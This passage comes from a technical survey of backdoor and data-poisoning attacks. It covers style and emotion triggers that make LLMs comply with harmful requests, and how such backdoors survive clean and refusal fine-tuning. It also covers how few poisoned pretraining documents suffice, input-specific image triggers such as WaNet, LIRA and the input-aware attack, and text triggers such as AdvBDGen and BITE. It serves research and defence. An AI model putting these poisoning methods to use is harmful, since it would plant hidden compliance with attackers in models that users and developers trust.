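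*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* comes closer to this test by adding superficial signs of emotion to 500 neutral instructions. The table gives the share that produced the attacker's sentence, averaged over four models:

| Change to the neutral instruction | Activation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Capital letters | 3.4% |
| Repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Emoji | 31.0% |
| All three | 45.3% |
| Full emotional rewrite | 98.4% |

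The paper presents these results as evidence that the model learned emotional style and not just its superficial signs. Activation fell only to 93.1% when those signs were removed from the full rewrites, which supports this. However, in the same table, emoji alone activated the backdoor 54.4% of the time on Qwen2.5, so a user could set it off by including an emoji in a polite request. Rewrites with the emotion taken out again never activated the backdoor, but the experiment did not include messages from people who were actually annoyed. Users who swear at chatbots are not rare, so someone would probably notice this trigger quickly.

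*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* measures compliance with harmful requests that lack the trigger. The rate was 2% to 10% with a Shakespeare backdoor and 3% to 23% with the syntactic backdoor. Questions that open with "how" fit the syntactic template and are a natural way to ask for instructions, so someone unaware of the backdoor could activate it by asking a harmful question.

The same experiments include a partial test of whether similar triggers also activate a backdoor. An unfamiliar word, "BadMagic", made models with a random-string backdoor comply 12% to 34% of the time, compared with 4% to 14% without it. The word had much less effect on models with a Shakespeare backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this more directly by using phrases that resembled their trigger. An equivalent test for a style trigger would use similar styles and natural examples of the style itself.

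### Whether later fine-tuning removes the backdoor

Wei and colleagues' support-ticket experiment shows that the backdoor works on a new kind of input. A company might also fine-tune the model on its own data before using it, but Wei and colleagues did not train their backdoored models any further.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* does test further training on clean data, with four passes for the instruction tasks. The table shows attack success before and after, including two versions of the syntactic template from *Hidden Killer*, called static and dynamic:

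| Trigger | Llama 2, instructions | Vicuna, instructions | Llama 2, AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional style | 99.55% → 94.10% | 99.30% → 90.40% | 100% → 99.95% |
| Syntax, static | 99.05% → 0.55% | 99.20% → 85.00% | 99.30% → 99.70% |
| Syntax, dynamic | 98.75% → 85.45% | 98.05% → 87.25% | 99.35% → 4.25% |
| Fixed phrase giving the year | 99.15% → 80.85% | 98.60% → 75.10% | 100% → 100% |

Emotional style was the only trigger of the four that stayed above 90% in all three settings. The paper suggests that a backdoor persists when clean training contains no examples of the trigger with normal replies. That is plausible, but the same explanation applies to the fixed phrase, which lost more of its effect on the instruction tasks. The syntactic results are too inconsistent to support a general conclusion. The static version almost vanished from Llama 2 on instructions but survived intact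 on news, while the dynamic version did the opposite.

A harder test is to train the model against the specific behaviour the attacker wants. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* fine-tuned backdoored Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests paired with refusals, without any trigger. Attack success fell only from 92.93% to 87.88% with Shakespearean English, compared with a fall from 83.84% to 57.58% for a random string and from 77.78% to 24.24% for the syntactic template. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* hypothesises that signals spread across a whole prompt leave more diffuse traces in a model and are harder to remove, which may explain the result. That hypothesis concerns triggers based on a prompt's meaning, but a style is spread across the prompt in a similar way.

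### How many poisoned documents are enough

The style attacks on generative models used about 100 to 364 poisoned examples, all added during fine-tuning. An attacker could also publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied how much poisoned text such an attack would require.

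They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document consisted of a normal opening, a fixed trigger string and random gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger string.

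At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues concluded that attack success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a fixed three-word phrase, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

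Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the study doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on a deployed chatbot. Their main experiments also used fixed triggers, though they mention syntax and style as more complex alternatives. Two later studies of pretraining used fixed strings as well. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used the rare string "cfnm", and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used a rare Unicode marker and an ordinary file path. The second study varied the topic and style of the poisoned documents so that the model would associate only the string with the attacker's output.

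For a style trigger, 250 poisoned documents may not be enough. A rare string almost never appears in clean data, however large the training set. Biblical English and legal prose are common on the web, so a larger training set contains more passages in these styles followed by normal text. Those passages would weaken the backdoor, so the number of poisoned documents needed might grow with the amount of clean data. Qi and colleagues saw this effect on a small scale when their syntactic trigger worked worst with the most common template. Fine-tuning sets contain far fewer passages in such styles, which may be why a few hundred poisoned examples are enough to plant a style backdoor during fine-tuning.

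Developers may also rephrase web text before training on it, which would damage many triggers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, GPT-4o-mini rephrased poisoned documents paragraph by paragraph. The harmful content survived in 70% of the documents designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, but the trigger string survived in only 6.7%. A style trigger might survive no more often, because rephrasing changes a passage's style.

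## Image triggers computed from each input

An attacker who has a neural network compute a trigger for each image wants the pattern from one image to reveal little about the next. A trigger depends fully on its input only if the pattern made for one image fails on another. Randomly chosen stickers vary from image to image but don't meet this condition, because any of them would set off the backdoor on any image. A defender who finds one sticker can therefore test it on other images.

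### Patterns that vary at random

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built three attacks whose triggers vary without depending on the image:

- **Random Backdoor** fills a small square with random pixel values, new ones for each image, and puts it at one of a few positions, four in the experiments.
- **BaN** (Backdoor Generating Network) draws the square with a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a pattern. This generator trains together with the classifier, so it learns patterns that the classifier picks up easily.
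- **c-BaN** (conditional BaN) also gives the generator the target class, so that each class gets its own kind of pattern.

With Random Backdoor or BaN, an attacker who wants a trigger for every class has to reserve separate positions for each one, because the pattern contains no information about the target. With c-BaN, the pattern indicates the class, so all classes can share the same positions.

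All three attacks succeeded about 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that Salem and colleagues sorted into eight classes. On CIFAR-10, with a trigger for every class, the backdoored models were 92.0% to 92.1% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 92.4% for a clean model.

BaN's generator produced nearly identical squares for MNIST until Salem and colleagues added a dropout layer, which randomly switches off parts of a network, at the end of the generator. When c-BaN could put its square anywhere in the image instead of in the small set of positions, both clean accuracy and attack success dropped significantly.

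An attacker who can only supply data can use Random Backdoor unchanged. To adapt the other two attacks to this setting, Salem and colleagues trained the generators on CIFAR-10, converted their patterns to greyscale and used them to poison MNIST. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time and needed a poisoning rate of about 10%, compared with 30% when c-BaN's generator and the classifier were trained together. An attacker can also print these squares and stick them on an object, because the pattern doesn't have to match the picture.

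### The input-aware attack

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, set out to make each trigger work on its own image and no other. Their generator g is an encoder-decoder, a network that compresses an image into a short internal description and expands this description into an output of the original size. From an image x it produces a pattern p and a mask m, which determines where the pattern appears and how strongly. The attacker combines them with an image as follows:

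B(x, g(x)) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel remains, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. This combination is the trigger function T(x).

The classifier f and the pattern generator train together. For each training image x with true class y, the training program picks a second image x′ at random and then chooses one of three modes:

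- **Clean mode**, 80% of the time: f receives x and should answer y.
- **Attack mode**, 10% of the time: f receives x with its own trigger, B(x, g(x)), and should answer the target class c.
- **Cross-trigger mode**, 10% of the time: f receives x with the other image's trigger, B(x, g(x′)), and should answer y.

The classification loss L_cla is the cross-entropy between the answer of f and the answer that the mode requires. A second term, the diversity loss, compares the two images with their two patterns:

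L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

The diversity loss L_div grows without limit as the patterns for two different images become alike. The more the images differ, the more their patterns must differ to keep the loss low. The total loss is L_cla + λ_div · L_div, and Nguyen and Tran set λ_div to 1.

### Two images in three modes

Take a photograph of a frog and one of a truck, with "airplane" as the target class. Training requires these answers:

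| Mode | Frog photograph | Truck photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No trigger: "frog" | No trigger: "truck" |
| Attack | Frog's own pattern: "airplane" | Truck's own pattern: "airplane" |
| Cross-trigger | Truck's pattern: "frog" | Frog's pattern: "truck" |

The truck's pattern appears twice in the table. The classifier must output "airplane" when the pattern is on the truck and "frog" when it is on the frog. Both images contain a pattern from the generator, so the classifier has to detect whether the pattern was generated for the image it is on.

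The classifier learned this well enough to apply it to new test images, whose patterns had not appeared in training. These are the results, in per cent, for a single target class. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| GTSRB | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

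Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when they carry another image's trigger. On CIFAR-10 it is 6.5 points below clean accuracy, so the triggers are not perfectly specific to their images. Even if every cross-trigger error on CIFAR-10 were an accidental activation, another image's trigger would have activated the backdoor on only about 13% of the images outside the target class.

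The test pairs images at random, and most random pairs look quite different, so it doesn't show whether a trigger would also fail on a near-copy of its own image, such as the next frame of a video. The trigger might still work on a near-copy, because the diversity loss allows similar images to have similar patterns.

### Why the attack needs both additions

Nguyen and Tran removed the cross-trigger mode and the diversity loss one at a time on CIFAR-10. Without the cross-trigger mode, clean accuracy and attack success stayed the same, but cross-trigger accuracy fell to around 10%. That is the target class's share of the test set, which suggests that the model classified nearly every image with a trigger as "airplane", even when the trigger came from a different image. The diversity loss still made the patterns differ, but the classifier was no longer trained to ignore patterns made for other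 images, so the triggers were reusable, much like BaN's.

Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The attack and cross-trigger modes then required the classifier to label the same picture with the same pattern as both "airplane" and "frog". Training failed, with clean accuracy, attack success and cross-trigger accuracy all stuck at 10%. The contradictory labels explain why attack success and cross-trigger accuracy couldn't both be high, but not why the classifier also failed on clean images, which carry no pattern. Presumably the conflicting examples made training unstable. When the cross-trigger mode was removed as well, training worked again and produced an ordinary fixed trigger, as in *BadNets*.

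Cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 80% to 93% as the cross-trigger mode's share of training rose from 2.5% to 50%.

The cross-trigger results also suggest that the triggers don't work simply by ruining the picture, since the model still recognises most pictures with a pattern generated for another image. But some of the success may not come from the backdoor, because the generator may also have learned to produce adversarial perturbations. These can mislead a model without a backdoor, and they could likewise work on one image and fail on the next. Nguyen and Tran remark that dynamic triggers are hard to tell apart from such perturbations. Running the triggered images through a separately trained clean model would show how large this effect is, but their main results don't include that comparison.

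The attack has two practical limits. The attacker needs the picture to compute its trigger, and so cannot print a sticker in advance. The trigger patterns are also visible, and Nguyen and Tran call them unnatural.

### WaNet's single warp

A year later, the same two researchers tried to make the trigger less visible with *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. They argue that people easily notice something that doesn't belong in a picture but are bad at noticing small distortions of its shape.

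The attacker lays a coarse grid of k × k points over the image, gives each point a random shift, and scales the shifts to an average size s. The attacker then interpolates between the points to get a smooth warping field M, with one shift for every pixel, and limits the shifts so that none reaches beyond the image's edge. The trigger function moves the image's content according to M. The experiments used k = 4 and s = 0.5.

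The attacker creates M once and uses it for every image, in training and afterwards. Researchers often list WaNet among the input-dependent attacks, and the pixel changes differ between images. For example, shifting plain sky changes almost nothing, while shifting the edge of a sign changes many pixels. But because M is fixed, WaNet's trigger depends on the input in a weaker sense than the input-aware trigger does.

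Poisoning with warped images alone gave high clean accuracy and attack success, but the model learned to respond to traces that warping leaves in individual pixels instead of to the particular warp. This exposed it to trigger inversion, so Nguyen and Tran added a noise mode. They warped 10% of the images with M and gave them the target label, and warped another 20% with M plus random noise and kept the correct labels. Like the cross-trigger mode, the noise mode supplies examples that resemble triggered images but lack the actual trigger.

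The results for one target class, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy with a noisy warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| GTSRB | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
| CelebA | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |

The choice of M made little difference. Eight models with eight random fields averaged 99.40% success on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The attack still succeeded on 96% of the warped ones.

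Forty people took part in a visibility test after learning how each attack worked. For each attack, they saw 25 genuine traffic signs mixed with 25 triggered versions and judged whether each was genuine. They took 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, compared with at most 8.7% for the four older triggers, and mistook 17.4% of the genuine signs for warped ones. Clues such as a round sign that wasn't quite round helped them spot the other warped signs. People who didn't know about warping would probably catch fewer.

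### A hidden string in every image

WaNet and the input-aware attack assume that the attacker controls training. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents an image-dependent trigger for an attacker who can alter only the training data.

One attack borrows a method for hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network takes an image and a short string and returns a nearly identical image that contains the string. A decoder network is trained alongside it to recover the string. The training loss penalises visible changes to the image and errors in the recovered string, so the encoder learns to hide the string as faint noise spread across the image and adapted to its content. The attacker then uses the trained encoder to add the same string to some training images and gives them the target label. The victim trains a model on the poisoned data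 in the normal way and never sees the encoder.

The experuments used photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and the faces of 100 celebrities from MS-Celeb-1M. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on the photographs and 100% on the faces, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Poisoning 2% was enough for more than 95% success on both. Li and colleagues report success rates of 0.0% and 0.1% for models trained on clean data, so the poisoning accounts for practically all of the effect.

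Li and colleagues also tested whether the noise works only on its own image, by taking the noise that the encoder had added to one test image and adding it to another. The attack's success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on the faces. They suggest that the faces are so similar that one face's trigger works on another. They had aligned and cropped all the faces, which would make them more alike. The attack on faces still fits their definition of sample-specific, which only requires the triggers to differ between images.

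An encoder trained on faces gave 99.4% success on ImageNet, and one trained on ImageNet gave 99.5% on faces. The encoder's triggers sometimes worked on images other than the ones they were made for, while input-aware triggers rarely did. These published results are hard to reconcile with *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023), which criticizes the input-aware attack for triggers that are often not exclusive to one image and the encoder attack for a generator that doesn't transfer.

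"Invisible" also overstates how subtle the trigger is. The encoder changed some pixel values by as much as 83 on a 0 to 255 scale, while the faint transparent square that Li and colleagues used for comparison changed them by at most 23. They argue that the square still shows on dark backgrounds and that their own images look natural, citing example pictures as evidence.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) applies the method beyond research datasets, to models from phone apps. It uses the same kind of encoder and decoder to make a separate hidden trigger for each image.

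### Learning the trigger function

An attacker who controls training can also let the classifier influence the hidden noise. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) point out in *LIRA* that most attackers define the trigger function by hand, for instance as a small patch or a slight warp. LIRA instead learns a generator that changes each image so slightly that people should not notice, and training searches for the generator and classifier that work best together.

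The search has two stages. In BackdoorBench's implementation, the generator and the classifier first train together, then the generator stays fixed while the classifier continues to train. The second stage presumably helps because the trigger no longer changes as the classifier learns. Doan and colleagues report 100% success on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and T-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

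As with the input-aware attack, it would help to know how a clean model responds to the images behind that figure. This matters more for LIRA, because a faint change that a network has optimised against a classifier is made in nearly the same way as a standard adversarial perturbation.

### Separate triggers for parts of a class

*LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) makes the trigger depend on the image without computing a new pattern. The attacker chooses a single source class, divides its images into a few partitions and assigns each partition its own trigger, a plain coloured patch. If the source class is cats, for example, a cat image is misclassified as the target class only when it carries the patch assigned to its partition. The attacker keeps the partition rule secret.

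The rule can use a visible attribute, such as the species of a bird, or features that people can't interpret. For the second kind, Cheng and colleagues run the images through an existing network and group them by the similarity of their internal representations. They then train another classifier to assign new images to these groups, because applying the grouping method directly to new images had worked poorly.

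Poisoning alone doesn't tie the patches to their partitions. Cheng and colleagues compared three training methods on CIFAR-10 with four partitions. These are the shares of source-class images, in per cent, that the model sent to the target class:

| Training examples | Correct patch | One wrong patch | Several patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch with the target label | 98.80 | 97.86 | 97.88 |
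| The same, plus wrong patches with the true label | 94.20 | 18.95 | 73.88 |
| The same, plus pairs of a correct and a wrong patch with the true label | 91.40 | 14.15 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the model learned to associate any patch with the target class. Adding correctly labelled examples with a wrong patch mostly fixed this, but the model still predicted the target class when the correct patch appeared next to a wrong one. The third method, which Cheng and colleagues call trigger focusing, adds examples of such pairs. For each partition, it covers only six of the fourteen possible wrong combinations, all single patches or pairs, and the model generalized to the rest.

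Across four datasets, seven network designs and several ways of partitioning, the correct patch worked 89.0% to 96.5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that wrong patches and combinations of patches worked at most 6.87% of the time on average. This average makes the attack look more selective than it is, because most of the cases are combinations, which almost never work. In the four-partition test, single wrong patches worked 14% of the time, and 27% in the worst case. Correct patches also worked 11% to 20% of the time on images from other classes, which LOTUS is not supposed to affect.

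### What varies and who can use it

| Attack | What differs between images | What stays the same | Control of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Backdoor | A square's pixels and position | The set of positions | Not needed |
| BaN, c-BaN | A square's pattern and position | The generator and the set of positions | Not needed with a ready-made generator |
| Input-aware | A visible pattern that matches the image | The generator | Needed |
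| WaNet | Which pixels change, and how much | The warping field | Assumed |
| Hidden string | Faint noise that suits the image | The encoder and the string | Not needed |
| LIRA | A faint learned change | The generator | Needed |
| LOTUS | Which of a few patches works | The patches and the partition rule | Assumed |

The input-aware attack and LIRA need control of training because their generators learn from the classifier as it trains. It is less clear that WaNet and LOTUS need it. Both papers assume the attacker controls training, and Cheng and colleagues also put WaNet in that category. But WaNet's modes only change images and labels, and LOTUS's trigger focusing only adds training examples. An attacker who could only supply data might achieve much the same by adding fixed copies of these examples to the dataset. For WaNet, that would mean altering 30% of the data, though two thirds of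 the altered images would keep their correct labels.

### Class-imbalanced data

Most of these experiments used datasets with similar numbers of images in each class. Real datasets are often long-tailed, with many images of a few classes and few of the rest. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) studies attacks on such data. Its supplement, published with the 2026 conference version, compares a new attack with the input-aware attack and WaNet on long-tailed versions of three datasets.

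The new attack also generates a trigger for each image. It learns which data augmentations, such as cropping or rotation, to apply to the training images. It chooses them for each class of clean images and for each individual poisoned image.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over common, medium and rare target classes. Logit adjustment corrects for class imbalance by favouring rare classes. The vision transformer is a newer network design than those in the original papers.

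| Dataset and setting | Input-aware | WaNet | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logit adjustment | 88.76 | 95.74 | 96.24 |
| CIFAR-100, logit adjustment | 97.93 | 93.24 | 98.49 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 96.08 | 95.49 | 98.57 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 96.67 | 26.81 | 98.64 |

Imbalance did little harm in most of these settings. The main exception for the input-aware attack was CIFAR-10 with logit adjustment, where the success rate was 97.50% with a rare target class but 74.83% with a common one. Logit adjustment favours rare classes, so it works against a backdoor that targets a common class, which would explain the gap. On CIFAR-100, however, the input-aware attack's success rate stayed above 97% under logit adjustment for all three kinds of target.

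WaNet probably failed on ImageNet more because of the images than the class imbalance, since it remained effective on both long-tailed CIFAR datasets. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* also says WaNet has trouble with complex datasets. Nguyen and Tran had tested WaNet on images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and a slight warp may be harder to learn in larger and more varied photographs. Testing a balanced version of the same ten classes would show whether the imbalance was responsible, but the supplement doesn't include this test.

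The new attack also uses a diversity loss to make triggers differ, and the supplement reports that raising the weight of that loss from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the attack's success on long-tailed CIFAR-10 from 97.59% to 89.02%. Trigger strength had a larger effect. Success fell from 97.26% at a strength of 0.1 to 19.18% at 0.01, where the trigger was ten times fainter.

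## Text triggers computed from each input

The image generators are trained in small steps. If making a pixel slightly brighter would move the classifier towards the target class, the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust the generator to brighten it. Text doesn't allow such small changes. No word lies partway between "film" and "movie", so choosing between them provides no gradient for training the generator.

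*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) points out a second obstacle. Much of the information in a photograph is irrelevant to its class, so an attacker can hide a faint pattern in it. A sentence has far less irrelevant information, so almost any change to it is visible or alters its meaning.

### A continuation as the trigger

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, avoid the gradient problem by using a text generator that is not trained with the victim model. The attacker only needs to supply data. In their dynamic sentence attack, a language model continues each input, and the continuation is the trigger, so the trigger differs from input to input. To attack a toxic comment filter, they added these continuations to some toxic training comments and labelled the results harmless.

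One generator was an LSTM trained on 9,571 comments from the same source as the victim's data. The other was PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model), which steers GPT-2 towards a chosen topic and needs no such comments.

They also attacked a question-answering model that finds answers in a given passage. They planted the sentence "An apple a day keeps the doctor away" in the passage and had the generator write a question based on the passage. The backdoored model was supposed to answer that question from the planted sentence.

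| Task | Generator | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Clean score (model without backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | LSTM | 1% | 99.40% | 94.73% (94.80%) |
| Toxic comments | PPLM | 3% | 97% | 94.72% (94.80%) |
| Question answering | LSTM | 0.5% | 98.36% | 80.30% (79.74%) |
| Question answering | PPLM | 0.5% | 92.16% | 78.65% (79.74%) |

For comments, the clean score is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. For questions, it is the share of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

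The question-answering attack replaces the user's entire question. In one example, the LSTM replaced a question about who had negotiated a capitulation with "Where he was used?" The backdoor matters only if someone submits that replacement question. With only 50 poisoned questions, the LSTM version succeeded 88.73% of the time. The lower figure of 27 examples in the paper's abstract comes from a different attack, which swaps letters for lookalike characters.

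In a third task, a backdoored English-to-French translator added a sentence about election information to its translations. The LSTM version succeeded more than 92% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, and its translation quality was close to a clean model's. The training set had 40.8 million sentence pairs, so 0.2% is still about 82,000 poisoned pairs.

### What the continuations have in common

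Li and colleagues checked whether the model had learned the topics of the continuations. The PPLM training triggers covered seven topics, including law, religion and space, while the test triggers covered only the military and monsters. The attack on the comment filter still reached 97%, so topic can't explain the result. Many continuations also contained insults, so the model had not simply learned to respond to polite additions.

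A more informative control used sentences written by people. At 1% poisoning, adding a random sentence from the LSTM's training comments to each poisoned comment gave an attack that succeeded only 38% of the time. Drawing from just 100 of those sentences raised the success rate to 98%, presumably because each sentence appeared often enough for the model to learn it as a fixed trigger. The LSTM's continuations never repeated, yet they worked about 99% of the time, so they must have shared some property that the human sentences lacked.

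That property is probably a set of patterns in the generator's output. The LSTM tended to repeat itself, and in one example it wrote "i am not sure what you are doing" twice in a row. PPLM's continuations had a length limit and often broke off mid-sentence. The backdoor would then resemble BGMAttack's, whose trigger was ChatGPT's word choice. Li and colleagues suspected something similar but left identifying the exact feature to later work.

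The 38% is also a rough upper limit on how much of the success comes from burying an insult in more text, since the human sentences did that too. This limit holds only if the original comment stayed intact. Li and colleagues describe the continuation in some places as added to the text and in another as replacing its second half, which could remove the insult. They don't report running the triggered comments through a clean model, which would have settled this.

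### Learned synonym choices

*Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduces learnable word substitution, an attack that replaces some of a text's words with synonyms and uses the choice of synonyms as the trigger. The trigger and the victim model are trained together, so the attacker must control training. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) describes a "trigger inserter" that keeps changing the combination of substitutes until the victim reliably predicts the target label.

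According to Cheng and colleagues, the method calculates a probability distribution over the possible words at each position, using learned weights and the words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model). Picking one word from that distribution is still an all-or-nothing choice. The standard way to train through such a choice is the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which temporarily replaces the chosen word with a blend of all the candidates:

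aₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

ẽ = Σₖ aₖ · eₖ.

In this formula, pₖ is the probability of candidate k, eₖ is its embedding, and gₖ is random noise that makes the result behave like a random draw. The victim model receives the blend ẽ in place of a word's embedding. For example, the blend could be 0.9 times the embedding of "movie" plus 0.1 times the embedding of "picture". A small change in the probabilities changes the blend slightly, so gradients can pass from the victim's loss back to the inserter. The temperature τ controls how mixed the blend is. At a low temperature, one weight is close to 1 and the blend is close to the embedding of a real word. After training, the attacker uses real words instead of blends.

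The training loss combines the attack's success with fidelity to the original text, so the inserter is trained to activate the backdoor with as few substitutions as possible. A comparison in *AdvBDGen* lists the attack's poisoning rate as 10%. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) measured a success rate of 92.25% on SST-2, compared with about 59% for simple synonym substitution. The defence tested in that paper, which looks for words that don't fit their context, lowered the learned attack's success rate by only 2.69 percentage points.

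The victim model doesn't receive the words that the synonyms replaced, so it can only learn that certain words or combinations of words go with the target label. Joint training pushes the inserter towards substitutes that the victim can easily recognise, which would explain the large advantage over simple substitution.

### Paraphrases trained against two detectors

AdvBDGen attacks generative language models during preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers labelled by which one people preferred. The attacker rewrites some prompts and swaps the labels on their answers, so that the model learns to prefer the harmful answer when the prompt contains the trigger. The attacker can't change the answers and doesn't need access to the model's weights.

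A language model, the generator, rewrites the prompts, while a detector learns to tell the rewritten prompts from the originals. When Pathmanathan and colleagues used a single detector, the generator learned the easiest solution, a fixed trigger: it put the same phrase, "to the general public", in front of different prompts.

They therefore added a weaker detector that the generator had to fool. For an original prompt p and its rewritten version p′, the generator's score is

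S = similarity(p, p′) − α · E_strong(p′) + β · E_weak(p′),

where E_strong and E_weak are the detectors' errors, and α and β set their weight. The score is high when the meaning survives, the strong detector notices the trigger and the weak one misses it. (The formula printed in the paper has the last two signs reversed, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) The generator writes two versions of each prompt, and further training makes it favour the one with the higher score. Because the method ranks finished texts, it needs no gradient through individual words.

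The weak detector eventually learns to spot the triggers too, so the attacker uses a copy of the generator saved while the gap between the detectors is wide. The weak detector had 1.1 billion parameters and the strong one had 7 billion.

Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a set of about 75,000 prompts with ranked answers and tested on 512 more. They compared their triggers with a fixed sentence, "Now answer the question." These are the attack success rates:

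| Poisoning rate | Fixed sentence | AdvBDGen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 29% |
| 3% | 58% | 46% |
| 4% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% | 63% | 57% |

The paper calls the two kinds of trigger equally effective, but AdvBDGen is much less effective at low poisoning rates. Its 29% success rate at 1% poisoning also overstates its effect. An attack counts as successful when a separate scoring model rates the triggered answer worse than the untriggered one by more than a set margin, which is one standard deviation above the average difference for an unpoisoned model. If those differences are normally distributed, about 16% of the unpoisoned model's answers would also count as successes.

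The measure compares two answers from the same poisoned model, so it doesn't show whether poisoning made the model's ordinary answers worse and can't replace clean accuracy.

AdvBDGen's main advantage is that the attacker can easily find new triggers that work. Pathmanathan and colleagues generated 100 new versions of each prompt on which the attack had succeeded. At the generator's most varied setting, nearly all the versions were different, and 41% to 46% of them activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for an ordinary style paraphraser. The generator also produced triggers that worked on two victim models not used in its training.

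The published examples suggest that some of these triggers are less specific to their prompts than the description implies. In one version of the attack, the generator paraphrases prompts in an informal style, and all three examples of the harmful trigger attribute the question to a friend. The harmless paraphrases are also informal but never mention a friend, so a model could learn "a friend is asking" as the trigger and ignore everything else. In another version, the trigger is a short phrase at the start of the prompt, and the harmful examples all begin with "to", while the harmless ones begin with "at".

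### Words that already lean towards the target

The attack in *BITE* also changes each sentence differently, but its designers chose a trigger that is easy to describe: a long list of words that are unusually common in texts of the target class. They measure how strongly a word w leans towards that class by

z(w) = (p(w) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/f(w)),

where f(w) is the number of training texts that contain the word, p(w) is the share of those texts that belong to the target class, and p₀ is the target class's share of all the training texts. A word spread evenly across the classes scores zero.

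The attacker has a language model suggest words to insert or substitute in the target-class texts. The attacker then finds the word whose z-score these edits could raise the most, makes the edits, and repeats with another word. The labels stay correct. To attack a new text, the attacker goes through the chosen words in order and adds each one that fits, changing at most about a third of the text.

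With 5% of SST-2 poisoned, the strongest trigger words included "also", "perhaps" and "surprisingly". Before poisoning, "perhaps" appeared in only 4 positive and 7 negative texts, and the attacker added it 137 times to positive texts. The full list had 6,390 words, but most were so weakly associated with either label that they hardly mattered.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the results against BERT, in per cent, were:

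| Dataset | Success, biblical style | Success, syntax | Success, BITE | Clean accuracy, BITE (clean model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17.0 | 30.9 | 62.8 | 91.8 (91.3) |
| HateSpeech | 55.3 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 91.5 (91.4) |
| Tweets sorted by emotion | 20.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 80.6 (80.1) |

BITE benefits from patterns that exist before any poisoning, but the attacker needs word counts from the whole training set to find them. When the attacker could count words only in the poisoned texts, the attack success rate on SST-2 fell to 32.3%.

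Some of BITE's success may also come from edits that change a sentence's meaning. Annotators found that 78% of 60 poisoned SST-2 sentences kept their original label. One edit turned "a trashy, exploitative, thoroughly unpleasant experience" into "a very trashy, exploitative, and deeply emotionally charged film". *BITE* counts this as preserving the negative sentiment, but the edit removed "thoroughly unpleasant", the plainest criticism. The paper doesn't report how a clean model classifies the edited texts.

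It is clearer what the model learned from BITE than from the other attacks, because BITE creates links between single words and a label. For example, "perhaps" counts towards "positive" in any review. Removing every word with a z-score above 3 from the training data only lowered BITE's success at 5% poisoning from 66.2% to 56.7%, so most of its success came from the remaining links or the changed meanings.

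### Whether a trigger works on another input

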